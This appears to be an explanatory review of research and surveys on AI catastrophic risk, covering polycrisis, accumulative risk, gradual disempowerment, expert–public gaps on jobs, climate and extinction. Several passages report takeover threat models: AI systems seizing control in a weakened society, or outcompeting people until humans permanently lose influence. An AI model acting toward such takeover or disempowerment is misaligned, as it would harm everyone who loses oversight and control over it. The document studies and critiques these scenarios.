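A few governments, companies or individuals with the best AI could gain extreme power, then use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. Alternatively, competition could push organisations to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because any that refused would lose to their rivals. These systems might serve narrow interests, or pursue measurable targets such as economic growth at the expense of human wellbeing. People might then be unable to take back control.

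The remaining possibility is a deliberate takeover by AI systems. Bales accepts there are reasons to doubt this would succeed in a healthy society. In a weakened one, a less capable AI could succeed, because AI systems might already hold a lot of power and people would be slower to notice the danger and organise against it.

The argument has some tension, because interactions between harms are supposed to weaken governments, but a permanent dictatorship requires a very strong one. Bales replies that AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or first weaken a state and so allow a coup. Both are possible, but the second adds another step to a scenario that already has many.

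These outcomes also differ from the disasters people stockpile food for, because shops might still be full under a permanent dictatorship or in a world run by AI systems with poorly chosen targets.

Bales only briefly mentions crises that AI did not cause, noting in a footnote that a society with less capacity to respond would be more vulnerable to other potential catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The same argument would apply to a severe drought that AI did not cause, if AI had left governments less able to deal with it.

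### Sudden and accumulating risks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writing on AI existential risk concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt global disaster. She also describes accumulative risk, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

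Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. Political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate universal basic income. The richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

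In one scenario, a cyberattack using AI hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and the crash leads to riots. After years of disinformation, people don't trust the authorities who are trying to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario links mass unemployment and social breakdown in a single chain of events, but it isn't an ideal illustration of the theory. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents are a major disturbance that would be disastrous even for a society with low unemployment and reliable news.

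Kasirzadeh includes AI's energy consumption in a general list of social risks, but not in the 2040 scenario. Climate change is mainly an analogy, since each greenhouse gas emission seems minor while the total is dangerous. The scenario also has no food shortage, although a long blackout would surely stop deliveries and spoil frozen food.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread globally, but most of the disruption ended within a few years, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

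Vredenburgh, another philosopher, uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that debates about AI safety take too narrow a view of how an existential threat could arise.

### Losing influence without a crash

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns of a slow loss of human influence rather than a crash. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well now partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI can do all of this more cheaply, much of the pressure to look after people disappears.

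This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because companies and countries that insisted on having humans make decisions could fall behind.

Normally, one part of society can correct another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections can also do harm, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. Solving a problem in one part of society may also shift the burden to another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, but it would then depend on AI companies for revenue, and citizens would depend on the government. The danger can be seen in countries that live off oil, where rulers who don't need to tax their citizens have less reason to listen to them.

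Generous benefits may therefore not be enough to make mass unemployment safe. They could well prevent hunger and riots in the first few years, when they would be most needed. The risk Kulveit and colleagues describe would come later, if people who had lost all economic power tried to defend those benefits against a government that no longer needed its citizens.

The three accounts overlap a good deal, but differ in how the harm grows and where it ends.

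| | Polycrisis model | Accumulative risk | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong at first | Several distinct harms from AI | Many small disruptions by different AI systems | AI replaces people in work, government and culture |
| How it gets worse | Society loses its capacity to respond | Society becomes fragile until an event triggers collapse | Institutions stop needing people, and each weakens the others |
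| Possible result | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control or AI takeover | Irreversible collapse of civilisation | Permanent loss of human influence, perhaps extinction |
| Role of unemployment | Causes unrest and weakens the state | Part of the instability before the collapse | Removes people's economic power |

### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

Unlike these models, *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) starts with the crises already under way in the climate and the food supply, and treats AI as one pressure among many. The Cascade Institute published the report for the financial industry.

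They distinguish slow "stresses", which make a system fragile over years or decades, from sudden "triggers", which push it into crisis. A lightning strike can start a forest fire, but several seasons of drought make the fire much worse. People can measure the drought even though they can't predict the lightning. A virus that jumped from animals to people triggered the Covid-19 pandemic, but fast international travel and badly prepared hospitals had already made the world vulnerable.

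Crises in different systems can be connected in several ways, including through a shared stress. For example, a hotter climate damages both crops and roads, so both may fail in the same decade even if neither affects the other. People could therefore have good reason to expect several crises at once without believing that one causes another.

One crisis can also trigger the next, as when the war with Iran held up fertiliser that farmers need for the next harvest. Or two crises may keep making each other worse. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of climate change and international tension. Warming makes the world less stable, and unstable governments are worse at cooperating to limit warming.

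Their list of 14 global stresses does include AI, in last place, though the order isn't a ranking. They link it to six of the nine systems they consider essential to human life:

- infrastructure, because AI will automate hospitals, power grids and supply chains, and help attackers
- the economy, through job losses and inequality
- relations between countries, through an arms race and new weapons
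- social order and government, through misinformation and surveillance
- energy, through the electricity demand of data centres
- food, through the water that data centres use for cooling

AI, climate change, changes in the energy supply and political polarisation each affect the same number of systems, more than any other stress. These totals don't measure how severe the effects are, so a stress that slightly affected six systems would score twice as high as one that could ruin three.

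Lawrence and colleagues don't include the climate among the six systems they link to AI. This is odd, because they also report a forecast that data centres' energy demand will grow by 160 percent by 2030, which could more than double their carbon emissions. They may regard this as an indirect effect. Growing energy demand contributes to changes in the energy supply, another of their 14 stresses and one they do link to both the climate and food.

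### AI and the food supply

On food, Lawrence and colleagues mention AI in only one sentence, where they warn that data centres could cause water shortages and price increases for farms. Farming accounts for about 70 percent of the fresh water that people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Data centres use a tiny fraction of that, so they threaten farmers in particular dry districts more than they threaten the world's food supply.

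Lawrence and colleagues recommend tracking AI with measures that include databases of AI incidents and cyberattacks, and an index of how safely AI companies behave. None of these would record, for example, a farm losing its irrigation water to a data centre.

Farms also use AI directly. In 2022, Asaf Tzachor and colleagues warned in Nature Machine Intelligence that agricultural AI could rely on poor data, raise yields at the expense of the environment, and expose many farms at once to accidents or cyberattacks. The last risk closely resembles that of planting a field with a single crop. Lawrence and colleagues point out that such a field may resist some diseases completely but be wiped out by another. If thousands of farms used the same AI system to decide when to plant, one error could affect them all in the same season. If they used different systems, or farmers were willing to overrule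 the software, most of the harvest would survive.

AI could also cause hunger without reducing harvests. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. The economy grows, but necessities, presumably including food, become too expensive for many people, and businesses stop supplying customers who have little money. This is the clearest expert account of how AI-driven unemployment could lead to hunger. It requires governments to let people starve in a rich economy, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that governments would stop needing their citizens.

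The link from climate change to hunger has much stronger support, but AI has little part in it. In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had neglected the worst possible outcomes of warming. They named famine and malnutrition as one of four main threats to human life, along with extreme weather, conflict and diseases spread by animals such as mosquitoes. Adding AI to this account would require evidence that it makes one of the four much worse, for instance by causing enough emissions to change the course of warming or by making wars more likely.

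Other researchers have studied the last step, from food shortages to unrest. In a 2023 study, Aled Jones, Sarah Bridle and colleagues asked British food experts how likely the United Kingdom was to have unrest that injured one person in 2,000, or more than 30,000 people. Forty percent put the chance at 20 percent or more within ten years, and 80 percent put it that high within 50 years.

For the next decade, most of these experts thought the most likely cause would be a problem with distributing food, not a shortage of food overall. AI could contribute to such a problem, for example through a cyberattack or software failure that emptied supermarket shelves while warehouses were full. But the study was about unrest and the food system, not AI, so it supports the claim that food problems could lead to unrest but doesn't show how much AI would add to the danger.

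Each link in the chain from AI to hunger to unrest has some expert support, but support for the link from AI to hunger is weak. Seven of the 14 stresses that Lawrence and colleagues list affect food, and AI is the newest and least studied of these. AI could also help food production by forecasting bad weather or detecting crop disease early.

### Is "polycrisis" only a buzzword?

Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New study ahead of Davos* (2026) explains that "polycrisis" became a popular policy slogan before most researchers adopted it, which left the term with several conflicting meanings. It warns that careless use could turn the word into a "catch-all cliché".

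In *More than a buzzword?*, Delannoy, Leveugle and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what experts mean by "polycrisis". They asked 50 experts to arrange 33 statements about the concept from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then looked for groups of experts who had arranged them similarly.

Experts fell into four groups in how they approached polycrisis. Some focused on whether researchers can analyse a polycrisis at all, some saw it as shocks spreading through networks, some concentrated on global governance, and some wanted a stricter definition. Some experts blamed capitalism and the legacy of colonialism, while others blamed the number of connections between modern systems. All four groups agreed that a polycrisis crosses borders and sectors, and that the term is more than a buzzword.

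That last result is weak evidence. The researchers recruited people who had published on polycrisis, attended workshops about it or joined specialist networks, and few such people would call the concept meaningless. Only 50 of the 166 experts contacted for *More than a buzzword* took part, and most of them were in Europe or North America. The four views also explain only about half of the variation in the answers, so even people who favour the term "polycrisis" disagree considerably about what it means.

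A better defence of the term "polycrisis" is that a strict definition rules out some uses. If crises must be causally connected to count, a writer who uses the term has to explain how they are connected. Bales does this, and the paper's argument would still hold if "interacting harms" replaced every "polycrisis". The term would be a problem only if a writer used it instead of giving that explanation.

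### Can anyone test these stories?

Long causal scenarios are hard to test, and each extra step makes them less likely. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires roughly seven events: the cyberattack, the blackouts, the market crash, the riots, the failure of international cooperation, the wars, and an irreversible collapse. If each had an 80 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 21 percent chance (0.8⁷). At 50 percent per step, the chance would be less than 1 percent. But many other sequences could also lead to collapse, so the total risk is higher than the risk of any one scenario.

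In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to predict. She argues that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how the world works, but a realistic theory can still be too vague to be proved wrong. She proposes monitoring for early signs of instability and running computer simulations. Monitoring would be useful, but simulations can only show what follows from the assumptions researchers put into them.

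Lawrence and colleagues argue that if stresses keep growing, some trigger will almost inevitably cause a crisis. Their argument has a similar problem, because they don't say when the crisis will happen, so a year without one can't count as evidence against them.

Kulveit and colleagues come closer to a testable claim by suggesting ways to measure AI's influence, including its share of the economy, the proportion of major business decisions it makes, and how much popular culture people still create. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. If highly capable AI spread through the economy for another decade and workers' share hardly changed, the argument that AI will remove people's economic power would look much weaker.

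Researchers can also test individual links against history. Delannoy is helping to develop a long-term database of past shocks and crises, according to KTH, a Swedish university. Such a database could show how often unemployment has led to unrest, or failed harvests to war. It would be less useful for testing links that depend on AI replacing nearly all human work, since that has never happened.

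### AI's benefits and people's resistance

This account could be too gloomy if AI also helps people solve problems, perhaps by strengthening defences against hackers, making governments more effective and creating new kinds of work. Bales acknowledges these possible benefits but sets them aside because they might plausibly fail to prevent the harms. Bales compares this approach to that of NASA engineers, who study how a mission could fail without claiming that it will. This is a fair reason to leave the benefits out, provided that nobody treats the result as a forecast. To estimate the odds of failure, the engineers would also need to know how reliable the rocket's parts are.

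Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group leave out public resistance. Jedlička argues that in their accounts society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, and every feedback loop makes matters worse. Real people organise, protest, vote and refuse to use things, so the future is likely to contain more reversals than these scenarios allow.

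The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both include resistance in their accounts, though they assume it would usually fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI surveillance could help governments prevent protests. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens resisting surveillance and governments responding with more of it.

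Recent events support each side a little. The local votes against data centres in November 2026 are the kind of opposition Jedlička has in mind. But a company that can't build in one town may build in another, and competition between places would then defeat the resistance, much as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Preventing that would take national rules, and probably international ones.

Jedlička also suggests that fear itself could cause a crisis. People act on their beliefs, whether or not they are right. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expectations of extremely powerful AI could cause a similar break in society, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity," even before anyone has built such AI. For example, students might abandon careers that would have been safe, or voters might turn to extremists because they expect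 to lose their jobs.

This would make public fear one of the causes of a catastrophe. Jedlička supports the idea mostly with historical parallels and sociological theory, and offers them as a guide to what could happen, not as proof. Fear can also prevent what people are afraid of. Customers worried about a bank may demand stricter rules while it is still sound, and voters worried about AI may likewise demand stricter rules before a crisis.

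## Where do public fears and expert assessments agree and differ?

The public and experts both now rank AI among the most serious risks of the next decade, and both doubt that governments are ready for it. They disagree most clearly about jobs, where the public is much more pessimistic than AI researchers. The widest disagreement about human extinction is among experts. Hardly anyone has asked either group about AI and food shortages, or about how likely several crises are to happen together.

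### One list of risks for both groups

Every year, the insurer AXA asks experts and the public about the same list of risks. For AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions and 24,000 members of the public in 19. Both groups ranked 20 risks by their potential impact on society. The survey was meant to look five to ten years ahead.

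In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), experts ranked AI and big data first, ahead of climate change, for the first time since the survey began. The public ranked climate change first, in every age group, and AI second. The ranks for earlier years come from AXA (2023) and AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025).

| Year | AI's rank among experts | AI's rank among the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14th | 19th |
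| 2023 | 4th | 11th |
| 2024 | 4th | 10th |
| 2025 | 4th | 7th |
| 2026 | 1st | 2nd |

Public opinion seems to have changed in the same way as expert opinion, about three years later, but people didn't necessarily learn from the experts. Experts may have encountered AI at work earlier, and everyone has been reading the same news since.

Some of the latest rise may come from a change in AXA's list of risks. The 2025 list had 25 risks, including four technology risks other than AI, such as "disruptive technologies" and "risks related to smart and autonomous systems". If AXA dropped or merged some of those four, people who would have chosen them may have chosen AI instead.

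In 2025, 82 percent of AXA's "experts" were its own employees, mainly in risk management, and most of the others worked in finance. AXA included all staff who answered, whether or not they specialised in any of the risks. These respondents probably know more than most people about insuring against floods or hackers, but they have no obvious advantage in judging what AI will do in 2035.

AI can rank high even if few people consider it the worst danger. In the 2025 survey, respondents chose their top five risks, with a first choice earning five points, a second four, and so on down to one for a fifth. Suppose 60 percent of people put AI fourth and 20 percent put war first. Those choices would give AI an average of 1.2 points per person and war 1.0, so AI would rank higher even if nobody put it first.

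The 2025 list had a separate item for "risks related to the future of work", so someone worried about AI and unemployment could have chosen either. Future of work didn't reach the global top ten among experts or the public, though experts in Africa ranked it tenth. The list had no item on food. The closest item, natural resources and biodiversity, ranked sixth among experts and was not in the public's top ten.

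Among people who chose AI in 2025, 50 percent of the public and 43 percent of experts said their main concern was advanced AI threatening human interests and rights. That concern could refer to a machine nobody can switch off or to a government using facial recognition on protesters.

Experts had much less faith in the authorities than the public did. Of those who chose AI, 11 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public thought public authorities were well prepared for it. Ipsos reports that the experts' figure was 9 percent by 2026, and only 3 percent in Europe. Experts also had less faith in the authorities on climate change in 2026 (13 percent, compared with 30 percent of the public). If experts know more about what governments have done, the public may be too trusting.

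The two groups also agree that crises have become more common, with 95 percent of experts and 94 percent of the public saying so in 2026. AXA sees this as confirming a "polycrisis" in which risks are increasingly interconnected. But respondents could believe that crises are more common without believing that one causes another.

### The disagreement about jobs

Pew offers a better comparison of views on AI itself, because its experts work on the subject. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts were U.S.-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Pew didn't weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession.

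| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| The same, about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| The same, about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| The same, about bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
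| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |

Experts worry about false information and bias as much as the public does, but are far less worried about jobs. Both groups answered the same questions about the same period, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

Experts' optimism about jobs doesn't seem to come from doubts about what AI can do. When McClain and colleagues asked about particular occupations, 62 percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Many experts presumably think that new kinds of work will replace the old, but that is an economic claim, and people who design neural networks may have no special insight into it.

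Experts also have more to gain from AI. Three-quarters of them expect it to benefit them personally, and people who expect a technology to seriously harm the country are unlikely to build a career on it. On the other hand, the public may overestimate job losses because the closure of a call centre gets more news coverage than a gradual increase in hiring elsewhere.

Experts also differ a good deal among themselves. Sixty-three percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 36 percent of female experts. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business.

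The size of the gap today is uncertain. Pew Research Center found that the share of the public expecting fewer jobs had reached 71 percent by June 2026, but there is no comparable new figure for experts. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) explains that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index still relies on the 2024 data. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, and experts may also have become more pessimistic.

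### What specialists in AI risk fear most

The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) work specifically on AI's dangers, whereas Pew's experts work on AI of every kind. This is the Delphi study whose definition of a catastrophe includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an equally grave harm to something like democracy.

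The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

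They did this for two versions of the future. In "business as usual", governments and companies take no extra precautions against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
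| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems able to cause mass harm through misuse or by accident, for instance by deception or by designing weapons. "Misalignment" means AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or countries to release unsafe systems.

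Unemployment and environmental harm weren't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but they were among only five that stayed above 10 percent with mitigations. One expert said that data centres will keep using energy whatever the safety rules, and another that inequality is already deeply entrenched. So these specialists take seriously the everyday harms that the public fears, and regard them as hard to fix.

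In a different question, open to the whole panel, respondents named the three risks that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 percent), disinformation and influence (22.1 percent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 percent each). Inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and misalignment were not in the top five.

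If the experts had picked their three risks at random, 12.5 percent of them would have chosen each risk (3 ÷ 24). The leading concern got only about twice that share, and nearly three-quarters of the panel left it out, so the claim that "experts" fear one thing above all describes a minority of them.

The panel's worries didn't always match its estimates of harm, either. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more prominent in people's minds, especially outside their own field. Experts, like lay people, can worry most about the risks that come to mind most easily.

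Power centralisation is closer to public concerns than the term suggests, because its definition includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and growing inequality. In the King's College London study, 65 percent of the British public thought those benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Experts who warn of power centralisation and workers who fear losing out may well have the same future in mind.

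The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy are to AI risks. Information, finance and national security scored highest. Agriculture and food services were among the less vulnerable, with typical ratings of two or three out of five. Farms use less AI, so its failures would harm them less directly. But the experts rated only the risks from AI itself, not what a drought or fertiliser shortage would do to a country already in trouble because of AI.

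These numbers may overstate expert concern, because experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and those asked about their own specialism may be more worried still. Financial damage alone can also count as a catastrophe, so an expert could give environmental harm a 12 percent chance of causing one while expecting nobody to die.

It would be a mistake to combine the figures into one forecast. Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If each had exactly 10 percent and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

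1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent.

If the outcomes always happened together or not at all, the combined chance would be 10 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't measure this chance and that the outcomes are probably correlated. In the Delphi study, they asked about each risk separately, as is done in most public polls.

Experts and the public are closer on what to do. The panel thought that AI users and other affected people were the most exposed to harm, and that AI developers and governments had the greatest responsibility for preventing it. In Pew's surveys, 55 percent of the public and 57 percent of experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Both groups worried more that regulation would be too lax than that it would go too far.

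### AI beside war and climate change

Experts rank AI much higher among global risks over ten years than over two. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* draws on the views of more than 1,300 experts, who judged risks for 2026, for the two years to 2028 and for the ten years to 2036. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years but fifth over ten, the largest rise of any risk. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which includes trade wars and sanctions, ranked first over two years, and extreme weather ranked first over ten.

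The public also distinguishes between short-term and long-term risks. Only 23 percent of American adults told Verasight they were worried about losing their job to AI during 2026, while about 70 percent expect fewer jobs over 20 years. Comparing a two-year expert ranking with a 20-year public forecast would show a large gap even if both groups held the same beliefs.

The Forum also asks its experts which risks could lead to which others, something most pollsters never ask the public. Inequality had the most links for the second year running, which fits the expert scenarios in which AI does harm by making a few people rich and many poor. However, these links reflect experts' beliefs, and the actual links may be weaker or stronger.

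The United Nations surveyed 1,300 "stakeholders" in 155 countries for its 2026 report. Respondents considered inaction on climate change the most important of 28 risks, and 36 percent expected a large-scale war within a year. Concern about AI and other new technologies, including the concentration of power, rose sharply. Concern about pandemics and other biological risks fell the most, six years after Covid-19, so expert attention seems to follow events much as public attention does.

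There is little sign of a general split between experts and the public on climate change. In AXA's survey, the public ranked it first and experts ranked it second, and the United Nations' respondents also put it at the top. Climate change missed the top ten in the Chapman survey, but that survey measured how afraid Americans were, not how serious they considered the risk.

Specialists in global catastrophes work with a shorter list. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), prepared for the US government, covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It doesn't list unemployment or food shortages as separate hazards, although a nuclear war or a huge eruption could ruin harvests around the world. Specialists would often classify the hunger people fear under the hazard that caused it.

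### How likely is an existential catastrophe?

The public's estimates of the risk of extinction are not very different from those of many experts. In one of the surveys of Americans described earlier, the median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction from any cause this century. In another, the median was about 15 percent for extinction from AI by 2100.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Some researchers gave very high figures, which raised the mean. The question had no deadline and included a future in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the researchers had more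 reason to give a high number than Americans who estimated the chance of extinction alone.

People with a good record of forecasting are more sceptical. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well at predicting events over months or a few years. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters. The median American's 5 percent is much closer to the specialists' figure.

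Nobody knows which group is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-term questions, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to events that have never happened. Specialists know the subject better but may have chosen it because they were already worried. The tournament also took place in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so its figures are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

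These estimates are compatible with the much higher ones in the Delphi study because the two used different definitions of catastrophe. The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people, and its estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, according to Saeri and colleagues. Their own panel counted any event that caused a million deaths or a large enough financial loss, even if nobody died.

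Later work by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the disagreement among experts goes deeper than a simple misunderstanding, because weeks of discussion did little to narrow it. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people with strongly opposing views on AI to work on the question. At the end, the concerned group still gave a median of 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so the gap is larger than it would be between two experts picked at random.

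Members of the public who put the risk at 15 percent and those who put it at 0.1 percent are both well within the range of informed opinion, so neither group can fairly claim that "the experts" are on its side.

### A lecture hall at Harvard

If people feared AI mainly because they didn't know the arguments, hearing the arguments should change their estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares tested this at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. He then talked for 35 minutes with Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience.

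About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. The main question was almost the same as one that AI researchers answered in 2023, but it included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 5–20 percent or 40–60 percent.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but the width of the ranges makes the change look larger than it was. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher answer afterwards, six gave a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

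People new to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Both groups are tiny, so the difference between them could easily be smaller in a larger study.

The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and their average estimate was already about 50 percent before Soares spoke. Those who stayed and filled in both surveys may have been more impressed than those who didn't. Some may also have felt they should give a higher number after the talk, though the survey was anonymous. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, so it can't show how much of the change would have occurred after a different talk, or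 how long the change lasted.

Soares was the speaker and co-wrote the study, so he had an obvious interest in the result. However, the surveys and full results are simple enough for others to repeat.

The experiment suggests that hearing an expert needn't bring lay people closer to expert opinion. The audience's estimates were already far above the researchers' median of 5 percent, and they moved further away, towards the views of one expert. A talk by a sceptical forecaster might have moved people in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi, whose experiments did have control groups, also found that reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing one.

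Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96 percent agreed afterwards. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70 percent of American voters agreed. Only about 40 percent agreed in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, so even on one campus the result depends heavily on who is asked.

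### Knowledge, values or wording

A gap caused by question wording should shrink when both groups answer the same question, as the apparent gap on climate change does. A gap caused by differences in knowledge should shrink as people learn more, provided that experts agree on what there is to learn. Differences in values can remain even when people expect the same events. For example, an engineer and a 58-year-old truck driver might agree that AI will replace two million drivers and create two million other jobs, but the engineer could call that progress and the driver could call it a disaster.

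No study has separated these causes properly, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above and in earlier sections.

| Threat | Public view | Expert view | Likely source of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 64% of Americans expected fewer jobs in 2024, and 71% in 2026 | 39% of AI experts expected fewer jobs in 2024; Saeri and colleagues' panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations | Mostly values and personal interests, with some difference in knowledge. Pew used the same wording for both groups |
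| Climate | First of 20 risks in AXA's 2026 survey | Second in the same survey; first of 28 for the United Nations' respondents | Little gap. Differences in other polls come largely from wording, such as "afraid" or "significant threat" |
| Food | No direct question about AI and food shortages | Saeri and colleagues' panel rated agriculture among the sectors less vulnerable to AI | Unknown, because the two groups haven't answered comparable questions |
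| Misuse | 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting alone | Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern, at 26.8% | Little gap in direction. The percentages differ because one question had two options and the other had 24 |
| Loss of control | 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Median estimates of existential catastrophe or extinction range from 0.12% to 20%, depending on the group | Wording explains much of it, since concern is not a probability. Experts' own disagreement leaves no single view to compare with the public's |
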